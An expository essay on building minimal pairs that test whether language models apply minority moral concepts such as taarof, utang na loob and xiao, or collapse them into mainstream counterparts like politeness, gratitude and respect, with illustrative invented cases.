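# Minimal pairs that separate minority moral concepts from their mainstream near-synonyms

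## What the test asks and why ordinary examples cannot answer it

Language models give advice on good conduct in many cultures and usually have the vocabulary for it. But a model can have a culture's word for a duty and still judge every case by a more familiar duty, such as plain respect or politeness. Researchers can check for this with pairs of short cases that differ only in one detail that matters to the culture's concept but not to the familiar one.

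*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) introduces taarof, the Persian system of ritual courtesy, with the example of a taxi driver in Iran who says "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. Under taarof, the offer is a formula. The driver doesn't mean to give a free ride, and the passenger should insist on paying. A passenger who knows only politeness as most English speakers practise it could thank the driver warmly and leave without paying.

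Taarof covers much more than taxi fares. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *TAʿĀROF* describes a "nearly untranslatable" complex of behaviour that marks differences in social status. Speakers choose words that lower themselves and raise the other person, so "I" may become *banda* (bondsman) and "you" may become "excellency". Taarof also includes conduct, such as letting another person go first through a door, or making or refusing extravagant offers. Iranians themselves often find it hard to tell a genuine offer from a ritual one, and a person who holds back may be told "please don't do taarof". Ghaderi's *How Ta'ārof works* (2025) studies natural conversations in families, workplaces and shops, and argues that theories of universal politeness do not capture these exchanges. It adds that Western listeners may mistake ritual insistence for dishonesty.

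Four terms follow from the taxi.

- A *minority concept* is a moral or social concept that is rare in a model's training text, however many people live by it. Tens of millions of people live by taarof.
- Its *mainstream counterpart* is the common concept closest to it in meaning, usually the one that serves as its translation. For taarof this is politeness: Gocheleishvili (2024), in *Traveling in Iran, the Taãrof*, lists "ritual courtesy" and "ritual politeness" among the English renderings.
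- A *separating case* is a case on which the minority concept and its counterpart give different verdicts. The passenger who accepts the ride is one.
- *Collapse* is a model's giving the counterpart's verdict where the question asked for the minority concept's. A model that calls the driver's offer taarof, and then approves of the passenger who accepts it, has collapsed taarof into politeness.

The case has to specify the passenger's reply. Under politeness, the passenger may accept the offer, but a polite person might well insist on paying. If a tester asks only what the passenger should say, and the model answers "insist on paying", the answer fits both concepts. A tester can separate the concepts by asking about a fixed act, such as whether the passenger may accept with thanks and leave. The answer is no under taarof and yes under politeness.

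### Four combinations of verdicts

Two concepts can combine in four ways on questions of that form. The scenes below come from TaarofBench, a benchmark of 450 such role-plays by Gohari Sadr and colleagues.

| | Politeness: acceptable | Politeness: not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Taarof: acceptable** | An honoured guest at a gala dinner accepts a souvenir from the branch manager | A host presses chocolate on a guest who has already declined it: "I won't take no for an answer" |
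| **Taarof: not acceptable** | The taxi passenger accepts the free ride with thanks | The honoured guest turns the souvenir down |

Taarof does not call for refusing the souvenir at the gala, because a refusal might seem disrespectful. English-speaking manners don't call for refusing it either. A model that has learned only politeness will therefore answer both gala questions correctly, as will a model that has learned taarof thoroughly, so adding more questions of this kind would not distinguish the two.

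The taxi and chocolate cases do distinguish them. In the chocolate case, the host's insistence counts as hospitality under taarof, but a non-Iranian participant in the study by Gohari Sadr and colleagues answered the host with "Excuse me? I said no!" A good test needs cases from both mixed cells, because a model that vaguely associates Iran with strict manners and tends to object to whatever happens there would get the taxi case right by accident and the chocolate case wrong.

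Ordinary examples tend to be cases where the two concepts agree. Encyclopaedia Iranica illustrates taarof with everyday gestures such as giving way at a door and offering someone the seat of honour, and notes that deferential language and polite behaviour of this kind are widespread in the world's cultures. A test author who collects clear, typical instances of taarof will therefore mostly collect cases that also count as politeness. Asking for a definition does not help either, because a model can repeat "ritual politeness" from a textbook without being able to apply it to any case.

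### What a random sample would show

Suppose that two concepts agree on 95% of everyday cases. A random sample of 100 cases then contains, on average, 5 separating cases. A model that has only the mainstream concept gets those 5 wrong and the other 95 right, so it scores 95%. In general, such a model's average score equals the share *a* of cases on which the two concepts agree.

Only five cases in a hundred separate a model that lacks the concept but scores 95% from one that has it and scores 100%, though most readers would take 95% for near-mastery. A small sample may contain none of these cases. With 20 random cases, the chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

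The problem is worse because insiders, meaning people who learned the minority concept by living among those who use it, sometimes disagree. The native Persian speakers whom Gohari Sadr and colleagues recruited agreed with one another about 88% of the time. Disagreement of that size could easily hide a five-point gap between two models.

A random sample would need about 2,000 everyday cases to yield 100 that separate the two concepts. A model that always applied the mainstream concept would still score 95% on the full sample, despite scoring zero on those 100 cases. This is why it makes sense to write separating cases deliberately.

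### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

A model can get a single separating case right without understanding the concept. It may have objected to the passenger accepting because the prompt mentioned Iran, or because the word "taarof" suggested a problem. To rule out these explanations, a tester needs a second case that keeps both cues and changes only the detail that should affect the answer.

To find out whether a language treats two sounds as distinct, linguists have long looked for two words with different meanings that differ only in those sounds, such as "pat" and "bat" in English. The difference in meaning must then come from the difference in sound. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1946 work by the linguist Kenneth Pike for the term *minimal pair*. In moral judgement, a minimal pair is two cases that are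 alike except for one detail.

Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to ten standard tests of language processing. They worried that systematic gaps in such tests let a model score well by following a crude rule. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, for example, the task is to say whether the first sentence implies the second. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared where the right answer was yes, so a model could learn to treat them as a sign of no. To address this, the researchers made small edits by hand to existing test items, usually changing the right answer. They called the edited versions of an item its *contrast set*, and measured how often a model got the original and all the edited versions right.

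The models of the day did much worse on the edited items. On a reading-comprehension test called DROP, a leading system's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it answered every item correctly in only 39% of the sets. Greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers' own scores on four of the tests fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points (nobody answered items they had written). Those systems are now several generations old and their scores can't be used to judge current models, but the result showed how far a high test score could overstate an ability.

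One of the ten experiments tested a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, on which word a phrase beginning with "with" belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders" the phrase goes with "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency" it goes with "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard collection of English sentences, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of the contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it favored one word or the other and almost never changed its answer in response to the rest of the phrase. A model that judges taarof by politeness would behave in much the same way. It would be right often enough to earn a good score, but it would ignore the detail that decides the case.

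Contrast sets can show that a model draws the line in the wrong place, but their inventors acknowledge that they cannot confirm it draws the line correctly, because nobody can write out every neighbouring case.

### Aiming the edit at one rival

In a contrast set, the edit typically only has to change the right answer. That requirement is too weak for minority concepts. If the gala guest's reply is changed from acceptance to refusal, the verdict under taarof flips, as a contrast set requires. But the verdict under politeness flips too, so a model that hasn't learned taarof still gets both versions right.

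The edit must also target one named mainstream counterpart, changing the verdict under the minority concept but not under that counterpart. A minimal pair that does this is a *separating pair*, and the fact changed by the edit is a *distinguishing feature*.

An office scene from TaarofBench can be turned into a minimal pair. A boss in Iran gets up to pour some coffee and offers the employee a cup. In the first version, the employee says "Yes please, thank you" straight away. In the second, the employee declines, the boss offers again, and the employee accepts with the same words. Both responses are polite. But Gohari Sadr and colleagues give the expected behavior as declining at first and accepting later, so the second version follows taarof and the first violates it because the initial refusal is missing. An Iranian might object that colleagues who have shared an office for years skip the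 ritual, so insiders have to confirm both taarof verdicts before the pair is useful.

The gain is that a wrong answer now has a definite reading. If a model fails an ordinary contrast set, it has missed something, and the tester must work out what. If it approves of both employees, it has done exactly what politeness predicts. (A model that approves of everything would do so as well, which is one reason to use more than one kind of pair.)

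A *reverse pair* provides a second check by changing the verdict under the mainstream concept but not under the minority one. For example, the employee could accept the first offer with thanks in one version and with a grumble about the wait in the other. The thanks are polite and the grumble is rude, but both versions violate taarof because the employee accepts at once. A collapsed model will wrongly change its verdict between the two versions, while a model that approves of everything will approve of both, so the pair distinguishes them. Because a model can easily get one case right by luck, testers usually count a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right, a score known as pair accuracy.

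### Why collapse matters

Wrongly accepting a free ride is a small blunder, but more is at stake when people need a concept to explain what has happened to them. Miranda Fricker (2007) coined the term *hermeneutical injustice* for the wrong people suffer when the shared vocabulary lacks a concept they need to make sense of their own experience. One of her examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, is sexual harassment before the term existed. Carmita Wood, a university employee, left her job because of it, and as the article *Hermeneutical Injustice* recounts, she could only report "personal reasons" and did not get unemployment insurance. Unlike Wood, people who live by a minority concept have a concept for their experience, but Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that they can still suffer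 the injustice, because the shared vocabulary contains only the meanings that nearly everyone can use. A group may therefore understand its experience perfectly well and still fail to communicate it. A collapsed model misinterprets what such a group means, and because it uses the right word, the speaker may not notice. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for the wider condition in which a system lacks the frameworks to interpret people's experience. To show that a given collapse is a harm takes further argument. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, hold that anyone who alleges erasure must specify, among other things, what the system has played down, what better output it could have given, and which existing injustice the output helps to reproduce. A separating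 pair can supply the first two but not the third, so for taarof, an everyday custom across a whole country, someone would have to argue separately that the output reproduces an existing injustice.

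## Choosing the concept and stating how it differs from the mainstream one

Before writing any pairs, a tester has to identify which familiar concept a model is likely to substitute for the minority concept, and where the two differ. For taarof, politeness was the obvious choice, but many minority concepts have several plausible counterparts. If the tester picks the wrong one, a model can pass every pair while applying another counterpart that the pairs don't test for.

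The Filipino concept *utang na loob* is a good worked example because it has many competing translations and Filipino philosophers disagree in print about what it requires. *Reassessing the Ethics of Utang na Loob* (Mabaquiao and Piamonte, 2024) describes it as a cultural value that obliges people to reciprocate significant help they received in a time of great need. *Utang* means "debt". *Loob* literally means "inside", but translators have also translated it as "soul", "will" and "conscience".

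### Finding the counterpart

The tester first lists rivals from four sources: dictionaries, published translations, insiders asked for the nearest equivalent, and the model itself. For utang na loob, Mabaquiao and Piamonte have already gathered much of the list. Besides "debt of gratitude", scholars have used "gratitude", "sense of obligation", "debt of good will", "debt of volition", "debt of prime obligation" and "debt of the inside".

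Most of these candidates fail because a counterpart has to be a concept that many people use to judge conduct. Otherwise, a model is unlikely to have learned it from its training text. Nobody outside the scholarly literature judges people for neglecting a "debt of volition", for example. The remaining candidates are gratitude, obligation in general, and debt in the ordinary financial sense.

Insiders may also suggest a concept from a neighbouring culture. Ibana (2022), in *Southeast Asian Notions of “Debt of Gratitude”*, follows Niels Mulder in listing Thai *nii bunkhun*, Indonesian *utang budi* and Javanese *utang kabecikan* as parallels to utang na loob. Any of them may be closer to it than gratitude is. But a model that mishandles a Filipino concept is more likely to substitute a concept common in English than a Javanese one, so the closest concept need not be the mainstream counterpart.

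The model's own gloss belongs on the list because it may show which meaning the model defaults to. *PaliBench* (Metzger and Phophichit, 2026) had ten models translate 1,700 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English and compared the results with published versions by three translators. The translators differ on central terms such as *dukkha*, which can become "suffering", "stress" or "unsatisfactoriness". Eight of the ten models came closest to Bhikkhu Bodhi's version on 63% to 74% of the passages. Metzger and Phophichit suggest that models tend to converge on the most conventional scholarly rendering.

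That reading is plausible but not certain. Bodhi's versions are also nearest the average of the three, so any translation close to that average would tend to resemble his. The comparison also covers whole passages, not single terms. Two models were exceptions to the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5's translations most often resembled those of Bhikkhu Sujato, who writes in a more modern style, and Gemini 3 Pro's split almost evenly between Sujato and Bodhi. A tester should therefore get the gloss from the model under test and not assume that all models share one. Asking the model to translate a few sentences that contain the word is probably better than asking it for a definition.

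The tester chooses among the remaining rivals by counting how often each one agrees with insiders' judgments. Suppose insiders judge 40 everyday cases of help given and received, and English speakers judge the same cases by each rival. If gratitude matches the insiders' verdict on 34 cases, obligation in general on 27 and financial debt on 15, gratitude is the counterpart. A model that treated utang na loob as a bank loan would make obvious mistakes even on ordinary questions. The cases should come from what insiders remember happening, because a tester who invents them will tend to favour the rival already in mind. If the model's gloss fits a different rival from the one with the highest count, it makes sense to write pairs against both.

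### Writing the difference in simple words

Ordinary definitions work poorly for comparing two concepts. Defining utang na loob as "a deep obligation to honour one's benefactor", for example, brings in English ideas of obligation and honour that may not fit the Filipino concept.

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard developed the Natural Semantic Metalanguage to avoid this. It consists of about 65 simple words, such as "someone", "do", "good", "want", "because" and "if", which they believe have equivalents in every language. A paraphrase may use only these words and a simple grammar. A writer therefore can't use "gratitude" to explain utang na loob, and differences that a translation would hide must appear as different lines in the two concepts' paraphrases. Other linguists dispute that the words are universal, but a test only needs paraphrases that insiders and English speakers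 both understand well enough to correct.

The rough drafts below follow this method but are not Wierzbicka and Goddard's own. The right-hand column draws on the scholarly accounts of utang na loob discussed later.

| | Gratitude | Utang na loob |
|---|---|---|
| The occasion | Someone did something good for me. | Something very bad was happening to me. I could not do much because of this. Someone did something very good for me at this time. |
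| The helper's reasons | This someone wanted to do something good for me. | This someone wanted to do something good for me. |
| What should follow | It is good if I say something good to this someone. It is good if I do something good for this someone. | If something bad happens to this someone after this, it is very bad if I do nothing when I can do something good. |
| After a return | After I do something good for this someone, it is not bad if I do nothing more. | After I do something good for this someone, it is all like before. |
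| If nothing follows | People can think something bad about me. | People can think something very bad about me. I feel something very bad because of this. |

A row that differs suggests a distinguishing feature. The last row is an exception because people's disapproval is part of the verdict, not a fact that a tester can edit into a case.

A minimal pair can't separate two concepts if it varies a feature that matters in the same way to both. In *Debts of Good Will and Interpersonal Justice*, De Castro prefers to translate *utang na loob* as "debt of good will" because the beneficiary owes a return for the helper's good will and not only for the benefit. He thinks "gratitude" misses this. Mabaquiao and Piamonte reply that people are grateful for good will too, for instance when friends pray for their success. If they are right, replacing a kind helper with a scheming one would change the verdict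 under both concepts, and the pair wouldn't separate them.

### What the sources support for utang na loob

Much of the scholarship goes back to two 1961 studies, Charles Kaut's on the Tagalogs and Hollnsteiner's *Reciprocity in the Lowland Philippines*. As Mabaquiao and Piamonte summarise Kaut, the debt begins with a gift rather than a loan. The helper gives without being asked, and whoever accepts is committed to granting the helper's later requests. People who don't want the debt should decline the gift, but declining can strain the relationship because it may look like a personal attack.

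De Castro sets stricter conditions for the debt to arise. The beneficiary must be in acute need, and the helper must act without outside compulsion, out of feelings such as sympathy or love, and without expecting a reward. Money from a neighbour who doesn't normally lend and has nothing to gain creates utang na loob, but a bank loan doesn't, because the bank is making money. A public official who only does their job may deserve thanks, but a resident they help owes them no personal debt, however desperate the resident's situation was.

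The official's case can separate the two concepts if the tester asks the right question. Asking whether the resident should say thank you doesn't separate them, because the answer is yes under both concepts, for both the official and the neighbour. The tester can instead ask about a resident who walks away and never acknowledges the help. This is a lapse in gratitude in both versions, but on de Castro's account it breaches utang na loob only if the helper acted as a private person.

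The clearest contrast is probably in repayment. An English speaker who has returned a comparable favour can usually regard the matter as settled without seeming ungrateful. Hollnsteiner distinguished utang na loob from exchanges in which both sides know what would count as full repayment. Without that measure, even a beneficiary who feels sure they have repaid with interest can't be certain that the helper agrees, so the relationship binds both of them indefinitely. Between equals, people try to return more than they received, while someone indebted to a person of higher status usually manages to repay only part. According to a Filipino proverb, money cannot pay the debt, and Kaut gave the example of a bunch of bananas that might call for a pig, a vote or a job on the municipal police force in return.

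Scholars disagree about whether the helper may demand a return. Kaut holds that the beneficiary is committed to meeting the helper's requests. De Castro argues that the helper has no right to demand anything, because a demand would show that the help wasn't disinterested, and concludes that the beneficiary's obligation is self-imposed. Mabaquiao and Piamonte object that this makes the obligation arbitrary and leaves no place for shame, the social penalty for ignoring it. A tester can avoid the dispute by having the beneficiary hear of the helper's trouble from someone else. The case should also state that the beneficiary can spare the help, because Kaut found that helpers may ask only for what they need and the other person can spare.

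The sources are less clear about kin. Filipinos often speak of a child's utang na loob to parents, and the eldest child in particular may feel it as a duty to support the family. This is compatible with De Castro's conditions, since parents normally act out of love as well as duty. Insiders are the people to ask whether the debt is also owed to the helper's children, or by the beneficiary's. Their answers may be changing. The Kellogg Institute has published a summary of fieldwork in a Philippine fishing village by a researcher who studies how people rely on utang na loob, reinterpret it or distance themselves from it under economic and environmental pressure.

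Family cases also involve another mainstream concept, because English speakers distinguish what children owe their parents from gratitude for a favour. A model could therefore correctly condemn a neglectful son without understanding utang na loob, so unrelated helpers and beneficiaries are safer for a first set of pairs.

Philosophers also disagree about how to treat morally troubling cases of utang na loob, which affects how a tester words the question. Jacklyn Cleofas, whom Mabaquiao and Piamonte discuss, considers the case of Pedro, whose friend Juan once helped to pay for his studies. Pedro becomes a manager, Juan loses his job, and Pedro uses his influence to get him a good position. Cleofas finds this morally repugnant because better candidates may lose out, and argues that utang na loob is a virtue only when people practise it justly. De Castro would exclude some troubling cases from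 the concept altogether. When a politician does favours to control people, De Castro calls the result a "debt of ill will" and not utang na loob. Mabaquiao and Piamonte treat utang na loob as a cultural value whose demands can be right or wrong by moral standards. They compare it to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it.

If a tester asks whether Pedro did the right thing, a model may say no on the grounds of fair hiring, and that answer doesn't show how it applies utang na loob. The tester would do better to ask whether utang na loob calls for Pedro to help, or to leave out details that raise a separate moral problem. Scholars also disagree about whether utang na loob is unique to Filipinos, but the test requires only that it differ from gratitude.

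### A different concept or a different custom

Suppose a young man stays seated when an elder enters the room, and everyone in his community thinks he has behaved badly. They may have a concept that English lacks, or they may show ordinary respect by standing, as other people do by taking off a hat. In the second case, a model that approves of the young man's behavior is missing a fact about local manners but has not mistaken one concept for another.

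To tell these apart, a tester can give people who know only the mainstream concept one extra sentence, "In this community, people show respect to an elder by standing up," and then ask them to judge a range of cases, including a man with a broken leg and an elder who has asked everyone to stay seated. If their verdicts now match the insiders', the difference was one of custom. Any remaining mismatches may point to features that distinguish the two concepts. The extra sentence can specify which act expresses respect, but not who deserves respect, when, or for how long, because those details would teach the concept itself and a match would no longer be evidence that the difference was one of custom.

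Utang na loob should count as a separate concept under this test. An English speaker who is told that Filipinos show gratitude by returning favours would expect the beneficiary to return one. Once the beneficiary had done so, the English speaker would presumably excuse a later refusal to help that insiders would still condemn.

Taarof is closer to the border between a collection of customs and a concept. An English speaker who is told that polite Iranians decline a first offer would judge the taxi and coffee cases correctly, but would wrongly expect the honoured guest at the gala to turn down the souvenir. A second sentence about honoured guests might fix that. With enough such sentences, a collection of customs becomes hard to distinguish from a concept, so the boundary is partly a matter of judgement.

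*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to investigate the question by experiment. It examines why British and American speakers interpret words such as "quite" and "very" differently. The words might have different meanings in the two countries, or the speakers might mean the same thing but follow different norms of politeness.

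In the first experiment, 49 people read short dialogues in which, for example, Amy tells a friend "You've been very helpful", and rated how helpful Amy had found the friend. British participants took "quite" as weaker than Americans did, and "very" as stronger. In the second experiment, with 39 people, a narrator used the same words instead of Amy. A narrator has no reason to flatter anyone, so a difference that came only from politeness should disappear. The difference disappeared for "very" but remained for "quite", which suggests that "quite" differs in meaning between the two countries. In a third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. Differences between the countries in these ratings did not explain the differences in interpretation.

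Machino and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a speaker who chooses words by weighing three things:

usefulness of a remark = (weight on information × how informative it is) + (weight on kindness × how kind it is) − cost of the extra words

The researchers fitted the model many times, each time allowing different parts to vary between the countries. Letting only the meaning of "quite" vary produced most of the improvement in fit. The fit improved further when the penalty for extra words and the weight on information could also vary, while removing the kindness term made almost no difference. The difference between the countries therefore came partly from word meaning and partly from the penalty for extra words. The samples were small, and the researchers acknowledge that their politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of kindness.

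The narrator experiment is the most useful part for work on moral concepts because it keeps the scene the same, removes the reason for the custom, and tests whether the difference remains. For utang na loob, a tester could remove everyone who might take offence by describing a case where the helper falls ill in a distant town, the beneficiary hears of it by chance and does nothing, and nobody finds out. If insiders still condemn the beneficiary, utang na loob is more than a local way of displaying thanks.

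### Can an outsider state the difference at all?

Some philosophers would doubt that a table of features can capture a concept like utang na loob. Bernard Williams (1985) used the term *thick concept* for concepts such as cowardice, brutality and gratitude, which both describe and evaluate an action. John McDowell (1981) had argued that people can't always separate the description from the evaluation. The actions that a community calls brave may have nothing in common that a person could recognise without understanding why the community admires them. An outsider who listed neutral features of past examples would then misjudge new ones. By this argument, "acute need, freely given help, no final repayment" is at best a summary of past cases of utang na loob.

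That may well be true, but a separating pair needs only one detail that changes the insiders' verdict in one situation, not the complete rule. The tester uses the list of features to decide what to write, and leaves the answer to the insiders. McDowell's argument is also strongest against descriptions that contain no evaluation, and the paraphrases above use "good" and "bad" throughout. Williams himself accepted that an observer can learn to predict how a community applies such a concept without sharing its values, if the observer understands the concept's point.

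The argument does limit what a good score can show, because a model might learn the listed features and still fail on a case that the list does not cover. A tester should therefore ask insiders to contribute some cases without showing them the list. If the list often predicts the wrong verdict for those cases, it is incomplete.

Hsieh and Lian (2026) raise a different doubt in *Language Unalignability*. They argue that some concepts have no faithful counterpart in another language, so a benchmark that assumes one is badly designed. A language model can convert each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers, which is a point in space. Similar uses are close together, and all the word's uses form a cloud of points. Hsieh and Lian treat translation as mapping this cloud onto the cloud of a word in the other language, and a faithful mapping has to meet two conditions.

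- It keeps the average meaning. The centre of the first cloud must land within a small distance of the centre of the second.
- It keeps the internal contrasts. Uses that were near neighbours in the first cloud must remain near neighbours after the mapping, so that the average change in their ranking by closeness stays below a set limit.

They call a pair of concepts *unalignable* if no mapping meets both conditions. Their example is the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work. A translator can render it as "good job" every time and get the average roughly right. But the Mandarin phrase also distinguishes between social ranks and acknowledges a debt, and the English translation loses these contrasts.

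The definition depends heavily on requiring each use to map to a real use of the other word. Without this requirement, a mapping could shift the whole cloud until the centres coincided, and any two words would meet both conditions.

The work is largely a position paper with limited evidence, and its main text doesn't calculate unalignability for any pair of concepts. In a preliminary translation test with ten sentences per language, translation quality varied with both language family and the amount of available text. Those two factors overlap, so the result doesn't show that the structure of the languages caused the failures. In an experiment on Yami, an endangered language of Taiwan, training that targeted supposedly language-specific parts of nine models had no demonstrated advantage over training that targeted random parts. That experiment tested translation of a whole language, so it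 provides little evidence about individual moral concepts.

Even if Hsieh and Lian are right, separating pairs remain possible, because the method does not assume that the counterpart is faithful. Gratitude qualifies as the counterpart of utang na loob because the two agree on most cases, and a tester should look for separating cases among the contrasts that gratitude loses. Hsieh and Lian's claim does count against relying on a single counterpart. Utang na loob between neighbours may be closest to gratitude, while a child's debt to parents may be closest to filial duty and a voter's debt to a politician closest to political loyalty. To cover all three, a tester would need a separate counterpart and set of pairs for each.

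## Writing the pairs

Once the tester has a counterpart and a list of distinguishing features, each feature can become a pair in five steps.

1. Pick one distinguishing feature.
2. Write a short case in which the feature is present and someone does something definite that a reader can judge.
3. Copy the case and change only that feature.
4. Work out the verdicts on both cases under both concepts. Unless only the minority concept's verdict changes, rewrite the case or drop the feature.
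5. Change some other detail to write a reverse pair, in which only the counterpart's verdict changes.

Many drafts will probably fail at the fourth step. For instance, turning a generous gift into a business deal may change the verdict under gratitude as well as under utang na loob.

The verdicts at this stage are only the tester's predictions. The two examples below are invented, and insiders would have to confirm their verdicts before anyone used them in a test.

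### Ana and the hospital bill

The helper's good will, which de Castro puts at the centre of utang na loob, can distinguish that concept from gratitude here. Gratitude may also depend on good will, so the case must include a return for the help that satisfies gratitude whatever the helper's motives were.

A first draft might compare a neighbour who paid for an operation without waiting for a request with one who lent the money under contract after the family came to him. That edit changes both the terms of the help and who made the first move, so a changed verdict could come from either. In the following case the neighbour always makes the first move:

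> Ana's father needed an urgent operation that the family could not afford. Their neighbour Ramon heard about it and paid the hospital, as a gift with nothing owed in return. Ana thanked him warmly and, over three years, paid him back in full. Now Ramon's daughter has found work in Ana's city and asks to stay with her for two months. Ana has a spare room, but she likes living alone and says no.

The tester makes the separating pair by replacing "gift" with "loan" and "nothing" with "interest", so Ramon pays "as a loan with interest owed in return". The tester then asks whether Ana's conduct is acceptable by the standard of utang na loob. The expected answer is no for the gift and yes for the loan. The expected answer by the standard of gratitude is yes for both, because Ana has thanked Ramon and returned his money.

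For a reverse pair, the tester keeps the gift in the story and changes "thanked him warmly" to "never thanked him". The verdict under gratitude changes from yes to no, but the verdict under utang na loob remains no because Ana turns the daughter away in both versions.

A model might still get all of these cases right by treating utang na loob as gratitude plus one extra duty, and disapproving of Ana whenever she neglects either. Another reverse pair can detect this by removing the acute need. Ramon lends Ana a ladder for the weekend, and she returns it and either thanks him warmly or never thanks him. Failing to thank him is ungrateful, but a borrowed ladder presumably creates no utang na loob, so the answer under utang na loob is yes in both cases.

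The table shows how five imaginary models would answer the question about utang na loob.

| | Surgery: gift / loan | Surgery: thanks / no thanks | Ladder: thanks / no thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned utang na loob | no / yes | no / no | yes / yes |
| Applies gratitude instead | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / no |
| Adds an extra duty to gratitude | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| Always approves | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
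| Always disapproves | no / no | no / no | no / no |

Only the model that has learned utang na loob gets all three pairs right. The separating pair alone can't distinguish a model that applies gratitude from one that always approves, or a model that has learned utang na loob from one that has only added a duty to gratitude.

The tester should then ask about the same cases by the standard of gratitude, for which the right answers are in the "applies gratitude instead" row. A model that gets both sets of answers right is responding to the feature that matters to the concept in question and ignoring the one that matters only to the other concept. If a model gives the same answers to both questions, it is treating the two concepts as one.

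Insiders might reject the surgery pair for several reasons. They may feel that Ana owes something to Ramon but nothing to his daughter. They may say that a neighbour who lends money to a desperate family shows good will even if he charges interest. They may also find it strange, or even insulting, that Ana paid back a gift.

English speakers could reject it too. Some may think it ungrateful to turn away the daughter of a man who paid for your father's surgery, but only if the money was a gift. The verdict under gratitude would then change along with the verdict under utang na loob, and the pair would no longer separate the two concepts. The tester could make Ana's return more generous, for instance by having her nurse Ramon through a long illness, until English speakers consider the matter settled. Insiders would then have to judge the new version, because a larger return might settle the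 matter for them as well.

Verdicts may also vary within the Philippines. For *Utang na loob*, Baldo and Quirante (2011) held focus groups on how Ilonggos, a people of the central Philippines, understand the concept. The Ilonggo version, *utang na kabalaslan*, was similar but not equivalent to an account of utang na loob based on *kapwa*, a Filipino idea of the self as shared with others, and repayment was one of the differences. This was an exploratory undergraduate project, so it can't settle much, but the difference matters here because Ana's case depends on what repayment achieves. A tester should therefore record which community's insiders confirmed the pair.

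### The stolen sheep

*Xiao*, usually translated as "filial piety", is the Confucian virtue of honouring and caring for one's parents. A model might confuse it with respect for older people in general.

The example comes from passage 13.18 of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, which Warp, Weft, and Way's *Episode 13 of “This Is the Way”* gives in Edward Slingerland's translation. The Duke of She tells Confucius about a man known as "Upright Gong", who reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that his people have a different idea of uprightness, in which fathers cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers. A test case based on this could read:

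> Wei learns that his elderly father, whom he deeply respects, has stolen a sheep. A neighbour asks what he knows about it, and Wei says nothing.

The other case changes "father" to "teacher". The question is whether xiao justifies Wei's silence, and the expected answer is yes for the father and no for the teacher. If "respect" replaces "xiao" in the question, the expected answer is no for both, since Wei can respect someone deeply without hiding a theft from the neighbours.

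The wording of the question matters more here than in Ana's case. Xiao has no bearing on whether Wei should protect his teacher, so it doesn't forbid him to. If the tester asked whether the silence was acceptable by the standard of xiao, an insider could reasonably answer yes for the teacher too, and the pair would fail.

For the reverse pair, the tester keeps the teacher and changes "stolen a sheep" to "failed an exam". Respect justifies keeping quiet about an old man's harmless embarrassment but not about his theft, so the verdict under respect changes. Xiao doesn't justify silence in either case, because the teacher is not Wei's parent. Keeping the father and making Wei rude to him would not work, because rudeness to a father violates both xiao and respect.

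Loyalty is another possible counterpart, besides respect. Many English speakers would hesitate, out of family loyalty, to inform on their own father, so a model that applied loyalty would answer the father and teacher versions correctly without having learned xiao. To separate xiao from loyalty, the tester can change "father" to "son". Loyalty plausibly justifies silence in both cases, but xiao is a child's duty to a parent and doesn't cover a father who protects his son. The passage in the *Analects* approves of both kinds of protection as forms of uprightness, so the question has to name xiao.

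Insiders are still needed when a pair draws on a famous text. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, calls the passage controversial and translates the key phrase as "does not disclose" where Slingerland has "cover up". Wei's behaviour fits both translations because he stays silent and tells no lie. *The Case of the Upright Man in the Analects* (2023) describes a conflict of deep intuitions that is still hotly debated, and sorts the arguments for Confucius's position into five types. People who live by xiao today may therefore disagree about the father. They may also disagree about the teacher, whom the passage doesn't mention, because according to a well-known Chinese saying, someone who teaches you for a day is your father for life. If insiders take that saying seriously, the tester could replace the teacher with a respected employer.

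A model may also recognise the story and repeat the standard commentary. The sheep is useful for explaining the method, but a real test should use a stolen bicycle or some other theft that doesn't point to the *Analects*. Choosing a different classical story wouldn't help much. Warp, Weft, and Way recounts Mencius saying that if the ruler Shun's father had killed a man, Shun would have given up the throne and fled with him. That story is also famous, and the crime is so serious that it would be harder to predict what insiders would say.

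### Keeping everything else the same

Changing one detail between two cases may introduce other differences. Length is the easiest of these to control. If the gift case has an extra sentence about Ramon's kindness, a model could respond to that sentence rather than to the gift.

Tone is harder to match. "Gift" is a warmer word than "loan with interest", and a model might judge Ana more harshly in the gift version simply because that story is warmer. The tester can reduce this difference by making both versions a loan and changing only "with interest" to "without interest". An interest-free loan from a neighbour in an emergency should still create utang na loob, though insiders would have to confirm that too.

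The edit should be at about the same place in separating and reverse pairs. If the separating detail always came early and the reverse detail always came just before the question, a model that gave more weight to recent text would appear more sensitive to the counterpart. The two cases should also be equally believable, because a model may respond to a strange story as if it were a trick question.

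Finally, no sentence should reveal the answer. "Ramon's family felt that Ana had forgotten what he did for them" gives the model the verdict, and even "Ana felt a little guilty" is a hint.

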